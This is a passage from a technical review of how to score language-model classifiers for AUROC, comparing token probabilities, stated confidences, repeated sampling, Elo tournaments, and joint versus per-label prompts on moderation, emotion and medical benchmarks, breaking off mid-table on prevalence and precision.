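One of the six models, LLaVA-NeXT, often wrote whitespace before its answer, so the score came from a position before the answer. Its average AUROC was 0.593, the lowest of the six, which may be partly due to the scoring rather than the model's ability to read retinal images. For the other five models, the answer in the text matched the more probable of "yes" and "no" at the first token in 98.4% to 99.9% of cases. Any evaluator using first-token scores can easily run this check. Rewording the prompt by adding an expert role or moving the yes/no instruction to the front changed no model's AUROC by more than 0.020.

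FOCUS excludes a row if the answer contains no recognisable yes or no, or if "yes" has no valid first-token score. Only 42 of 58,332 answers failed the first test, so the rule can hardly have affected the results. In a study of multiple-choice questions, *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) instead gave unreadable answers a score of zero and counted them as wrong.

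The choice between dropping a row and scoring it zero matters more for moderation, because a model might refuse to classify the worst messages. Dropping those rows hides the failure, while scoring them zero puts the worst positives at the bottom of the ranking and lowers the AUROC. Scores can also be missing because a service returns only the few most probable tokens. "Yes" will tend to be missing from that list for the clearest negatives, so dropping those rows removes the easiest positive-negative pairs. A score of zero is the better choice in this case.

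### Probabilities shared among the label names

An evaluator can get all the scores from one query by listing the classes as options A to G, asking for a letter, and reading the probability of each letter at the first token. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliable language models' answers are, computes this in two ways: as the raw probability of the letter, and as its share of the probability on all valid letters:

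score(label) = P(label's letter) ÷ sum of P(letter) over all the labels

Letters are convenient because each one is a single token. A name like "regulated or controlled substances" takes several, and its score is usually the average of their log-probabilities. This average tends to be higher for long names, because the last words of a name are nearly certain given the first ones.

The bigger weakness is that the scores must sum to one, so a strong rival lowers a label's score. Take the request to trade a pistol for cocaine, which is a positive for both drugs and guns, and a harmless question about how much codeine is in a cough syrup:

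| Message | Drugs | Guns | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistol for cocaine | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Codeine in cough syrup | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The invented model here gives a probability near 1 that the first message is harmful, yet it gives the harmless message a higher drugs score, so the pair is in the wrong order in the drugs sub-task. Asking a separate yes/no question about drugs for each message could have given 0.98 and 0.52. Sharing probability between labels is less of a problem in a multi-class benchmark, where only one label can be right, but in a multi-label benchmark it penalises the examples with several labels. Asking the model to write out a probability for each label doesn't help if the probabilities must add up to 1. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on measuring models' uncertainty, notes that with a prompt of this kind the chosen answer has to share its probability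 with the other candidates. When a model lists several labels in sequence, as Llama Guard does, each label can also affect the next.

### A confidence that the model states

When token probabilities are unavailable, the simplest method is to ask the model for a yes-or-no answer with a confidence percentage. The evaluator converts "yes, 85%" to a score of 0.85 for the label and "no, 85%" to a score of 0.15.

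Models use very few distinct numbers when asked for a confidence score. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to classify 872 film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and to give a confidence from 0 to 100. It used eight different values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly. A scale from 0 to 9 made this worse, with most answers being 8 or 9.

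This hurts most when a platform can tolerate very few false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) measured how many unsafe messages a model catches when the threshold lets it flag at most 1% of safe ones. Using token probabilities, the open-weight model QwQ-32B caught 30.6% on average over nine safety datasets. Using stated confidences, it caught 10.0% on average, and none on five of the nine datasets. A model can catch nothing at this threshold even if it ranks messages well. If 2% of the safe messages share the highest stated value with many unsafe ones, the model can stay within the 1% limit only by flagging nothing. The two kinds of score ranked the messages similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8.

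Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a fix for models that do return token probabilities. When the model writes "95", it also has a probability for every other digit in each of the two positions, and the evaluator can take the average over all of them:

confidence = sum of 10*d* × P(first digit is *d*) + sum of *d* × P(second digit is *d*), for *d* from 0 to 9

If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the confidence is (10 × 8.7) + 4 = 91. Computing confidence this way raised the number of distinct values on SST-2 from 8 to 630. The formula assumes that the two digits are independent, which is not quite true. It also assumes a two-digit number, so the evaluator has to handle 100 separately.

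### Repeated sampling and ties

The evaluator can also ask the same question *k* times, with some randomness in the model's output, and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. This works with any model, but *k* answers allow only *k* + 1 different scores. With four answers, every message gets 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so in a sub-task with thousands of messages, many pairs will be tied.

Ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If a model has a 90% chance of answering "yes" for every positive and a 60% chance for every negative, those probabilities rank every pair correctly, so their AUROC is 1.0. With one sample per message, the positive gets "yes" and the negative "no" in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs, and 58% of pairs are tied, so the expected AUROC is 0.36 + 0.58/2 = 0.65. It rises to 0.83 with four samples and 0.99 with 20. A model scored from four samples can therefore look much worse than the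 same model scored from its token probabilities.

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared these methods using Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets. Their AUROCs measure whether the model's correct answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones, whereas a per-label AUROC measures whether examples with the label score higher than examples without it. Their AUROC is undefined for a model that gets every answer right, because there are no wrong answers to compare with. Their figures are still a rough guide to how much information each score carries.

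| Score | AUROC, right against wrong answers | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.498 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.622 |
| Probability of the label token | 0.623 | 0.529 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over digit probabilities | 0.670 | not reported |
| Stated confidence, mean of four samples | 0.678 | 0.688 |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.689 | 0.682 |

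Stated confidence beat the token probability in Merdjanovska and colleagues' study but was far worse in Chegini and colleagues'. One reason is that Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged over the whole curve for right and wrong answers, while Chegini and colleagues looked at one strict threshold for safe and unsafe messages. Earlier studies disagree too. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which signal does better can depend on how the two are measured, even when the answers are held fixed.

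How software treats ties can also reverse a ranking of methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues use a curve that shows how accuracy rises as the model declines to answer its least confident cases. Agreement among four samples was the best of five methods when they joined the few available points with straight lines, but the worst when they used steps, which show only the thresholds a user can actually set. On an ROC curve, drawing a straight line across a group of ties is the same as counting each tie as half, which is what scikit-learn's AUROC function does. A user can reach the points along that line only by flagging tied examples at random. Merdjanovska and colleagues describe steps as the default for AUROC, which doesn't fit the half-credit rule.

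### Pairwise tournaments

*Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* (Yoon, Bulovic and Miller, 2025) gets a ranking from the model's text output alone by having the model compare two examples at a time. For CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the model sees two sentences and picks the more acceptable one. For CliniFact, a dataset of claims from clinical trials, it sees two claims with their abstracts and picks the one more likely to be true.

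The wins and losses go into the Elo system, which chess uses to rate players. Each example starts with a random rating around 1000. After each match the ratings change according to two formulas:

expected result for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

new rating of A = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If two sentences both have a rating of 1000, the expected result is 0.5, so the winner goes to 1016 and the loser to 984. If the loser then won a rematch, it would gain 17.5 points, because beating a higher-rated opponent earns more points. The final ratings are the scores used to compute the AUROC.

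Each example has one match per round. Yoon and colleagues tried pairing examples at random, pairing those with similar ratings (the "Swiss" system), and pairing those far apart in the network of past matches. No method was always best, and random pairing did surprisingly well. The AUROC levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds.

| Model and dataset | F1 from yes/no answers | Best F1 from the tournament | AUROC from the tournament |
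|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, CoLA | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CoLA | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.928 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CliniFact | 0.502 | 0.667 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CliniFact | 0.701 | 0.753 | 0.883 |

(In their prose, Yoon and colleagues give the CoLA F1 scores as 0.831 and 0.928, but those are the AUROCs in their own results table.)

The gains in F1 make the improvement look larger than it is. Yoon and colleagues used the correct labels to choose the round with the highest AUROC and then the best threshold on its curve, but they did not tune the yes/no answers this way. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 69% of the CoLA sentences are acceptable, so a model that called every sentence acceptable would have an F1 of about 0.82. Llama's plain yes/no answers scored below that, and much of its improvement in F1 comes from moving the threshold, so the AUROCs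 are the more convincing result.

The method takes many comparisons on a benchmark with many labels, because each label needs its own tournament. With 1,000 messages, 20 rounds take 10,000 comparisons per label, so seven labels take 70,000, against 7,000 plain yes/no questions. Rare labels make the method less efficient. AUROC depends only on pairs of one positive and one negative, and at a prevalence of 4%, only about 8% of random matches are such pairs. The other matches help only indirectly, by placing examples relative to future opponents. The ratings also depend on which other messages are in the test set, so a platform can't apply a threshold of, say, 1100 to a new message without first comparing it with others.

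### The AUROC of a bare yes/no answer

Some evaluators skip the scores, code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and compute an AUROC from those values. The result doesn't mean the same thing as an AUROC computed from graded scores.

With only two scores there is one useful threshold, so the ROC curve has one point between its two corners. Let *t* be the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. The curve goes in a straight line from (0, 0) to (*f*, *t*) and in another from there to (1, 1). The area under the first line is a triangle, *f* × *t* ÷ 2. The area under the second is a trapezoid with width 1 − *f* and average height (*t* + 1) ÷ 2. Adding them gives:

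area = *ft*/2 + (1 − *f*)(1 + *t*)/2 = (1 + *t* − *f*)/2

Since 1 − *f* is the true negative rate, the area is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. This average is usually called balanced accuracy, and McKinney and colleagues list it among the metrics that are useful when one class is rare. It is a reasonable metric, but it describes performance at only one threshold.

MedGemma-27B's chest X-ray results show how far apart the AUROC and the one-point area can be for the same scores. Its AUROC for recognising normal X-rays was 0.921. At the default threshold it always answered "no", so its one-point area is (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5, the same as for random guessing. At a threshold of 0.005, the one-point area is (0.945 + 0.696) ÷ 2 = 0.82.

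Comparing a one-point area with a scored classifier's AUROC is unfair to the model that only answers yes or no. Every pair in which both examples got the same answer is a tie and earns half a point. A scored classifier ranks those pairs and normally averages more than half a point on them. It would do worse only if its ranking among examples with the same answer were worse than random.

The published precision, recall and accuracy of the plain answers imply one-point AUROCs of about 0.68 for Llama and 0.85 for GPT-4o-mini on CoLA, and 0.65 and 0.80 on CliniFact. These are 0.08 to 0.2 lower than the tournament AUROCs for the same models. Some of that gap may come from comparing examples side by side, but some of it would appear if the same model gave a score with each answer.

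A fairer comparison matches the two models' false positive rates. If the yes/no model has a false positive rate of 0.14, the evaluator sets the scored classifier's threshold to give the same rate, then compares the two true positive rates. On an ROC plot, this means checking whether the yes/no model's point lies above or below the scored classifier's curve.

### Which models return token probabilities

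Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read all of its probabilities. The experiments with Qwen, Llama and MedGemma above rely on this. This access is disappearing for commercial models.

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says to remove requests for token probabilities unless the reasoning effort is "none", which means the model doesn't reason before answering. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two can't return probabilities. The same rule applies to temperature, which controls how random the output is, so an evaluator who samples a reasoning model repeatedly has to use the default temperature.

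Google added token probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. Google has since withdrawn them from newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer posting as J_Kvt found that they worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply was that this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer wrote that token probabilities had worked with Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro until the service began to reject the requests.

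Merdjanovska and colleagues list Claude and Amazon's Bedrock platform among the services that don't return token probabilities. Without these probabilities, evaluators of Claude, the latest Gemini models and OpenAI's strongest GPT-6 models have to rely on stated confidences, repeated sampling or tournaments. These models' scores will often be coarser than those of open-weight models, and the ties alone can lower their AUROC by several points.

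### Reading a score after the model has reasoned

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the first token belongs to the reasoning and its probability is not a score for the label. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* gives the same warning about its own first-token scores. The evaluator has to take the probability from the position where the model gives its answer.

To get a score, Chegini and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning, add the opening of a "classification" field to the text, and compare the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. When testing without reasoning, they add the field straight after the prompt. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) also found that where the score is read matters. Its token-based score reached an AUROC of 0.80 for telling right answers from wrong ones, but only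 when averaged over the tokens of the answer field.

In Chegini and colleagues' experiments, reasoning generally raised accuracy and overall AUROC, but it also pushed scores to the extremes. For a version of Llama-3-8B trained to classify unsafe text, most scores after reasoning were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for wrong answers, while many scores without reasoning were between 0.3 and 0.7. In one case, the model's probability that a safe message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. With so many safe messages scored near 1, a strict threshold could not separate them well from unsafe ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe messages without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

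The likely reason is that the answer token mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already written. Any doubt shows up earlier, in which line of reasoning the model happens to follow, so a single chain can't reveal it. This also fits Merdjanovska and colleagues' results, where the label token's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.623 to 0.529, barely better than random. Per-label AUROC can still rise when reasoning corrects enough answers to outweigh the loss of gradation in the scores.

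Sampling several reasoning chains per message would recover some of the uncertainty, but would take several times the compute. Chegini and colleagues found that averaging the score with reasoning and the score without it also helps, and takes less compute. On CovidQA, a dataset for detecting answers that their source doesn't support, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of the unsupported answers without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% with the two scores averaged, all at a false positive rate of 1%.

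## Does asking about one label at a time change the answers?

An evaluator can split a benchmark into one sub-task per label either when scoring the answers or when writing the prompts. A joint prompt lists all the labels and asks the model which ones apply, and the evaluator separates the answer by label afterwards. A per-label prompt asks about a single label, such as drugs, so each message needs one prompt per label. Scoring 1,000 messages on six harms takes 1,000 joint prompts or 6,000 per-label prompts. Llama Guard's single-category policies are an example of per-label prompts.

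A joint prompt can produce different scores from one-label prompts because the model sees the other labels. The same problem arises when language models grade a text against a list of criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the text is identical. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion at a time in its main runs to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others.

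### What happens when a model lists several labels

Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) studied the probabilities behind such lists in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*. They gave ten worked examples to Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and asked them to list every label that applies to a text. The datasets were tweets with 11 possible emotions (SemEval), Reddit comments with 27 emotions merged into seven (GoEmotions), Reddit comments with six moral values such as care and loyalty (MFRC, the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus), and synthetic puzzles about which objects are in which box. Each time a model chose a label, they recorded the probability of every label's first token and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1.

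One label usually had nearly all of the probability, especially in larger and fine-tuned models. The effect was weakest in the 8B model without instruction training, whose top label on SemEval typically had about 40%.

The label with the second-highest probability at the first step is often not the next one the model lists, which suggests that first-step probabilities don't reflect the model's confidence in every label. Depending on the model, a different label came next in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases on SemEval and 22.2% to 49.8% on GoEmotions. In at least 78.4% of those cases on SemEval and 91.3% on GoEmotions, the second-ranked label never appeared in the list. The label that came next instead typically had a probability close to zero at the first step.

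First-step probabilities are therefore poor per-label scores. Suppose that for a comment about a surprise party, the model gives joy 0.97 and surprise 0.01 at the first step. It lists joy, then lists surprise at the second step with a probability of 0.95. For an angry comment, it gives anger 0.90 and surprise 0.05 at the first step, and lists only anger. The first-step scores rank the angry comment higher for surprise, although the model listed surprise only for the party comment.

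One fix is to give each label the highest probability it reached at any step, which is 0.95 for surprise at the party. Ma and colleagues call this "max-over-generations". It needs no extra queries, but it needs access to token probabilities. With the 70B model, it matched the plain lists on GoEmotions, where both had an example-F1 of 0.39, and beat them on MFRC, 0.63 to 0.59. To compute example-F1, divide twice the number of correct labels for each text by the number of predicted labels plus the number of true labels, then average over texts.

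The worked examples in a joint prompt also affect how many labels the model lists. The share of texts that received several labels roughly followed the share of examples that had several. Showing mostly single-label examples will produce mostly single-label answers, which lowers recall on the labels that tend to come second.

### Which format gets more labels right?

Ma and colleagues also tried per-label prompts, which they call the "unary breakdown". Each prompt shows a text and one label and asks whether the label is "reasonable". The score is the probability the model assigns to that word. They avoided "yes" and "no" because those words sometimes led the model to favour the best-fitting label even when two labels applied.

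In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) compared asking a model 24 separate yes/no questions with asking for a single JSON answer that gives true or false for all 24 labels. The labels are emotions and other qualities of Polish texts, such as "funny", "political" and "vulgar". The study covered small models, including Gemma 3 1B and PLLuM-8B, a model adapted to Polish.

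Kumar made a similar comparison with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Diffusion language models fill in masked positions in a text instead of writing from left to right. The joint prompt lists the labels and ends with one masked slot for each label's "yes" or "no". The per-label prompt has one question and one slot.

| Model | Benchmark | Metric | Joint prompt | Per-label prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
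| Llama 3 70B | GoEmotions | Example-F1 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 70B | MFRC | Example-F1 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | GoEmotions | Example-F1 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | MFRC | Example-F1 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 1B, no fine-tuning | Polish texts | Macro-F1 | 0.250 | 0.363 |
| Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned | Polish texts | Macro-F1 | 0.712 | 0.722 |
| PLLuM-8B, fine-tuned | Polish texts | Macro-F1 | 0.812 | 0.801 |
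| LLaDA-8B Base | Reuters news topics | Macro-F1 | 0.109 | 0.382 |

The Llama results don't clearly favour either format. Each dataset had only 200 test texts, so a gap of 0.04 could easily be noise, and the 8B model did slightly better with lists on both datasets. Ma and colleagues also used two measures of how closely the scores matched the share of annotators who chose each label. Per-label prompts did much better than lists on negative log-likelihood (3.60 against 24.11 on GoEmotions, where lower is better), but this measure penalises confident mistakes severely, and a list gives only a yes or a no for each label. On total absolute difference, the formats were about equal on GoEmotions and lists were better on MFRC.

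Per-label prompts did worse than a joint prompt on HateXplain, where each post is labeled as exactly one of hateful, offensive or normal. The 70B model's F1 was 0.47 with per-label prompts and 0.58 with the joint prompt. Whether a post counts as "offensive" depends on whether "hateful" fits better, and a per-label prompt doesn't mention that option. Llama Guard's criminal planning category poses the same problem because it excludes messages that fit any other harm. A prompt that lists only that category has to state the exclusion, or the model will reasonably answer yes for many messages that the annotators put elsewhere.

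Langner and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored nearly the same on average with either format, but not on every label. PLLuM-8B's F1 for "vulgar" was 0.822 with JSON and 0.707 with yes/no questions, while for "calm" it was 0.343 with JSON and 0.427 with yes/no questions. The yes/no format had its clearest advantage before fine-tuning, which Langner and colleagues attribute to errors in producing the JSON. When they fine-tuned Gemma on 23 labels and tested it on the one left out, JSON was slightly ahead in macro-F1 (0.299 against 0.286) and far ahead in micro-F1 (0.340 against 0.178). The F1 scores might favour JSON a little because they measure agreement with labels that also came from a joint prompt. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, produced those labels by majority vote over three JSON responses per text.

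The biggest gap in the table arises because the diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, tended to answer "yes" in the first slot of the joint prompt. It did so for every Reuters article and for 99.4% of GoEmotions comments, although only about 5% of those comments have the first label, admiration. When Kumar reordered the labels, the problem moved to the new first label. Asking the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA-8B to write out the labels as a list also worked poorly. Its macro-F1 on Reuters was 0.208, against 0.672 with per-label prompts, because it repeated labels and produced fragments of their names. Part of this gap may be due to thresholds, since Kumar tuned them on 200 labelled examples for the per-label scores and a written list has none.

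Stronger models handle joint prompts better. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested eight commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on tweets with up to 25 questions per prompt. With up to 10 questions, accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of asking one question at a time for every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25 questions, seven of the models lost 1.6 to 6.1 points and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. A four-question prompt as long as the 25-question prompt did as well as a short four-question prompt, so the loss came from the number of questions, not the prompt's length. The questions covered different subjects, such as a tweet's topic and its stance on a law. Closely related labels, like hate and harassment, may interfere with each other more.

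### What the F1 results imply for AUROC

All of these comparisons use F1 or accuracy. No one seems to have published a comparison of per-label and joint prompts by AUROC. Wienholt and colleagues computed AUROCs from per-label prompts and put each label in a separate context so that later answers couldn't depend on earlier ones, but they didn't test a shared context.

The F1 results can't fill this gap, because a joint prompt can distort scores in two ways and only one affects AUROC. Kumar's first-slot problem may be mostly a constant shift. If the first slot adds the same amount to every comment's "yes" score, nearly every comment passes the threshold and the F1 for admiration drops sharply, but the AUROC doesn't change because the comments stay in the same order. When a strong label suppresses a weaker one, as in the surprise party example, the size of the distortion depends on the text,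 which changes the order and can lower the AUROC.

Another of Kumar's experiments shows how much F1 can change while the ranking stays the same. BART-MNLI, an older model that classifies text by testing whether one sentence follows from another, had a micro-F1 of 0.682 on Reuters with one threshold for all 20 topics and 0.790 with a separate threshold for each topic. The second figure is optimistic because Kumar chose the separate thresholds on the test data. The model's scores were the same both times, and so was every per-label AUROC.

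To find out whether the format affects AUROC, an evaluator has to score a few hundred examples with both a joint prompt and per-label prompts, then compare the AUROCs label by label. The fairest joint prompt for this comparison is probably one that asks for a separate confidence for each label without requiring the confidences to add up to 1.

### What it costs to ask K questions

With K labels, per-label prompts take K times as many queries but less than K times as much computation. Most of the computation in a yes/no query goes to processing the prompt, and the prompts for one text are nearly identical. With prefix caching, inference software such as vLLM can store the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them for any other prompt that begins the same way.

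It only works if the label comes last. Suppose the instructions take 100 tokens, the text 300 and the question about the label 15, and there are 24 labels:

- Without caching, the model processes 24 × 415 = 9,960 tokens per text.
- With caching and the order instructions, label, text, it reuses only the instructions, and processes 100 + 24 × 315 = 7,660 tokens.
- With caching and the order instructions, text, label, it reuses the text as well, and processes 400 + 24 × 15 = 760 tokens.

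Langner and colleagues timed these orders with Gemma 3 1B and found the last one fastest, with no significant effect on F1. For short texts, the 24 yes/no questions were even faster than the single JSON answer. Each yes/no question needs one output token, while the JSON answer has to name all 24 labels. The yes/no questions' advantage shrank as texts grew towards 8,000 tokens, probably because the cache could no longer hold all the texts.

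The saving is similar for images. Wienholt and colleagues found that MedGemma-27B took 78 milliseconds on one GPU to make a single yes/no decision, but about 200 milliseconds to decide on all 14 findings for a chest X-ray when they sent the questions together.

Evaluators who pay by the token have a stronger reason to combine questions. Pipal and colleagues calculate that coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls. Putting 25 texts and all four variables in each prompt reduces this to 4,000 calls and cuts token costs by more than 80%. Six of the eight models they tested lost less than 2 points of accuracy with as many as 100 texts per prompt. Putting several texts in one prompt adds another complication for a ranking metric, though, because a text's score may depend on which other texts share its prompt.

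Another way to save money is to ask only about the most promising labels. *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration* (2025) ranks the labels for each text with a retrieval step, asks about them one at a time, and can stop at the first one the model accepts. This is sensible for labelling data, but it leaves most pairs of texts and labels without a score, which is bad for AUROC. Kumar shortlisted 32 of 100 topics for each document in EURLEX57K, a collection of EU laws, and the shortlists contained 31.2% of the correct topics, about as many as a random choice of 32 would. If every topic off the shortlist gets a score of zero, even a model that ranks the shortlisted topics perfectly would have an AUROC of about 0.55 over all pairs of documents and topics.

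Decision models, a newer option, read a text or image with a list of questions and return a probability for every answer in one pass, without generating text. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) tested four of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on 86 medical tasks with AUROC as the main metric. The decision models took 0.34 to 0.44 seconds per request. Ordinary language models from the same families took 4.8 to 30.3 seconds, but their balanced accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher. Yang and colleagues put all the questions about a case in one request, so it's an open question whether the answers would change if each question were asked separately.

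### How the wording of the question changes the score

Per-label prompts remove the influence of the other labels, but they make the result depend more on how the evaluator words each question. Kumar changed only the question in the per-label prompt for LLaDA-8B's instruction-tuned version and kept everything else the same:

| Benchmark | Question | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Does the article "express" the label? | 0.606 | 0.672 |
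| Reuters | Is the label the article's "main topic"? | 0.805 | 0.688 |
| Jigsaw | Does the comment "express" the label? | 0.379 | 0.205 |
| Jigsaw | Does the comment "contain" the label? | 0.451 | 0.285 |
| Jigsaw | Would it be "classified as" the label? | 0.435 | 0.302 |

Changing a few words gained 0.2, as much as replacing LLaDA's base version with its instruction-tuned one. The Reuters figures come from a single draw of the 200 examples used to set thresholds. Averaged over three draws, micro-F1 rose from 0.628 to 0.781, while macro-F1 stayed at 0.66. Micro-F1 mostly reflects common topics, and company earnings alone account for about 40% of the articles, so the better wording seems to have helped mostly with common topics.

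The likely reason is that "main topic" is closer to what the Reuters labels mean. An article about an oil company's profits mentions oil, so a model could fairly say that it "expresses" crude oil, even if the annotators labelled it only as earnings. The new wording can lower the scores of such articles relative to those that are about oil, which raises the AUROC. If it only makes the model more likely to say "yes" to every article, without changing their ranking, F1 may change but AUROC won't. Kumar's results don't show how much of the gain comes from better ranking and how much from more "yes" answers.

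Wording can also lower scores. On European Court of Human Rights cases, asking about a "violation" of an article of the human rights convention lowered micro-F1 from 0.488 to 0.406. In *How Effective are Generative Large Language Models in Performing Requirements Classification?*, Alhoshan, Ferrari and Zhao (2025) ran over 400 experiments on sorting software requirements and found that prompts phrased as assertions worked best.

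Prompt changes seem to matter less when the question stays the same. The prompt variations in the FOCUS benchmark kept the same question and barely changed any model's AUROC, whereas using "express" or "main topic" makes the question different.

A label's name is part of the wording too. *SIGHT* (2023), a dataset of student comments, initially used a category called "gratitude", which the model applied to every comment that hinted at gratitude. Renaming it "thanks" brought the model's labels closer to the human annotators'. *SIGHT* then switched to a yes/no question for each category, which allowed a category to be described without being named.

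A label's AUROC therefore depends on the question asked as well as on the model's ability to recognise the category. If a model has an AUROC of 0.95 for threats and 0.80 for insults, it may be worse at recognising insults, or the question about insults may fit the annotators' rule less well. Using one template for every label doesn't solve this, because the template that produces "Does this comment contain a threat?" also produces the unnatural "Does this comment contain severe toxic?"

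An evaluator can separate the two explanations by trying several wordings for each label and measuring how much the AUROC changes. *Ranking-PE* (2026) automates this kind of search for medical diagnosis. It keeps the model's weights fixed, varies the prompt around the question of whether a patient has a given disease, and uses AUROC to select the final prompt. The evaluator has to choose the wording on separate validation data, or the test AUROC will be too high. This is hardest for rare labels, because a validation set may contain only a few positives and the best-scoring wording may have come out ahead by chance.

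## What does the imbalance created by the split do to each metric?

Splitting a benchmark into yes/no sub-tasks, one per class, makes each sub-task imbalanced even if the benchmark is balanced. With 20 equally common classes, each sub-task has one class as its positives and the other 19 as its negatives, so only 5% of the examples are positive. A model that always answers "no" is 95% accurate on every sub-task, even though it never identifies any class.

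In a multi-class benchmark with *K* classes, each example is a positive in exactly one sub-task, so the average prevalence is 1/*K* however uneven the classes are. In a multi-label benchmark, the average prevalence is the average number of labels per example divided by the number of possible labels. Kumar's Jigsaw sample had 0.2 labels per comment and six possible labels, so its average prevalence was about 3%. Individual labels can be much rarer. Foo and Khoo (2024) built *LionGuard*, a moderation model for Singapore's variety of English, from 138,000 forum comments, and the share of positives ranged from 7.3% for toxic comments to 0.06% for self-harm.

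Accuracy also looks high for models that pick a class for each example. When a model picks the wrong class out of 20, it produces a false negative for the true class and a false positive for the class it picked, but its other 18 answers are correct. If it picks the right class for a share *a* of the examples, its average sub-task accuracy is 1 − 2(1 − *a*)/20. Random guessing gets 90.5%. A model that is right 40% of the time, eight times as often as chance, gets 94%, which is still below the 95% from always answering "no".

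### Why AUROC does not depend on prevalence

The true positive rate is computed only from the positives, and the false positive rate only from the negatives. If an evaluator adds negatives whose scores follow the same distribution as the existing ones, both rates stay the same on average at every threshold, and so does the ROC curve. The pairwise definition also shows that AUROC doesn't change, because ten copies of every negative multiply both the number of correctly ordered pairs and the total number of pairs by ten.

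Precision is the fraction of flagged examples that are positive, so it depends on how many negatives there are, and so does AUPRC. AUPRC is usually estimated by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values measured as the threshold passes each positive.

The five messages used earlier to draw an ROC curve show the difference. The positives scored 0.9 and 0.6, and the negatives 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2.

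| Test set | Prevalence | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five messages | 40% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Ten copies of each negative | 6% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| The five messages and 27 more negatives, all scoring 0.1 | 6% | 0.98 | 0.83 |

If each negative is copied ten times, ten negatives score above the second positive instead of one, so precision at that point falls from 2/3 to 2/12. The 27 easy negatives raise AUROC because they score below both positives, but they don't affect average precision because the threshold reaches them only after passing both positives.

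Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, drew scores for 100 positives and 100 negatives, then repeated each negative 99 times, which lowered the prevalence from 50% to 1%. AUROC stayed at 0.866, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested a real model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Adding randomly drawn negatives changed AUPRC but not AUROC, while adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative changed AUROC but not AUPRC.

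AUROC depends on the kind of negatives, as the mixture formula for one-vs-rest showed, but not on prevalence. Extending a benchmark from 5 classes to 20 usually changes both. Any change in a label's AUROC then comes from how hard the new classes are to tell apart from that label, not from its lower prevalence.

### Why precision and F1 fall

If π is the prevalence, precision follows from the two rates:

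precision = (π × true positive rate) ÷ (π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Here is a model with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, tested on 10,000 examples at four prevalences:

| Prevalence | Positives | Positives caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
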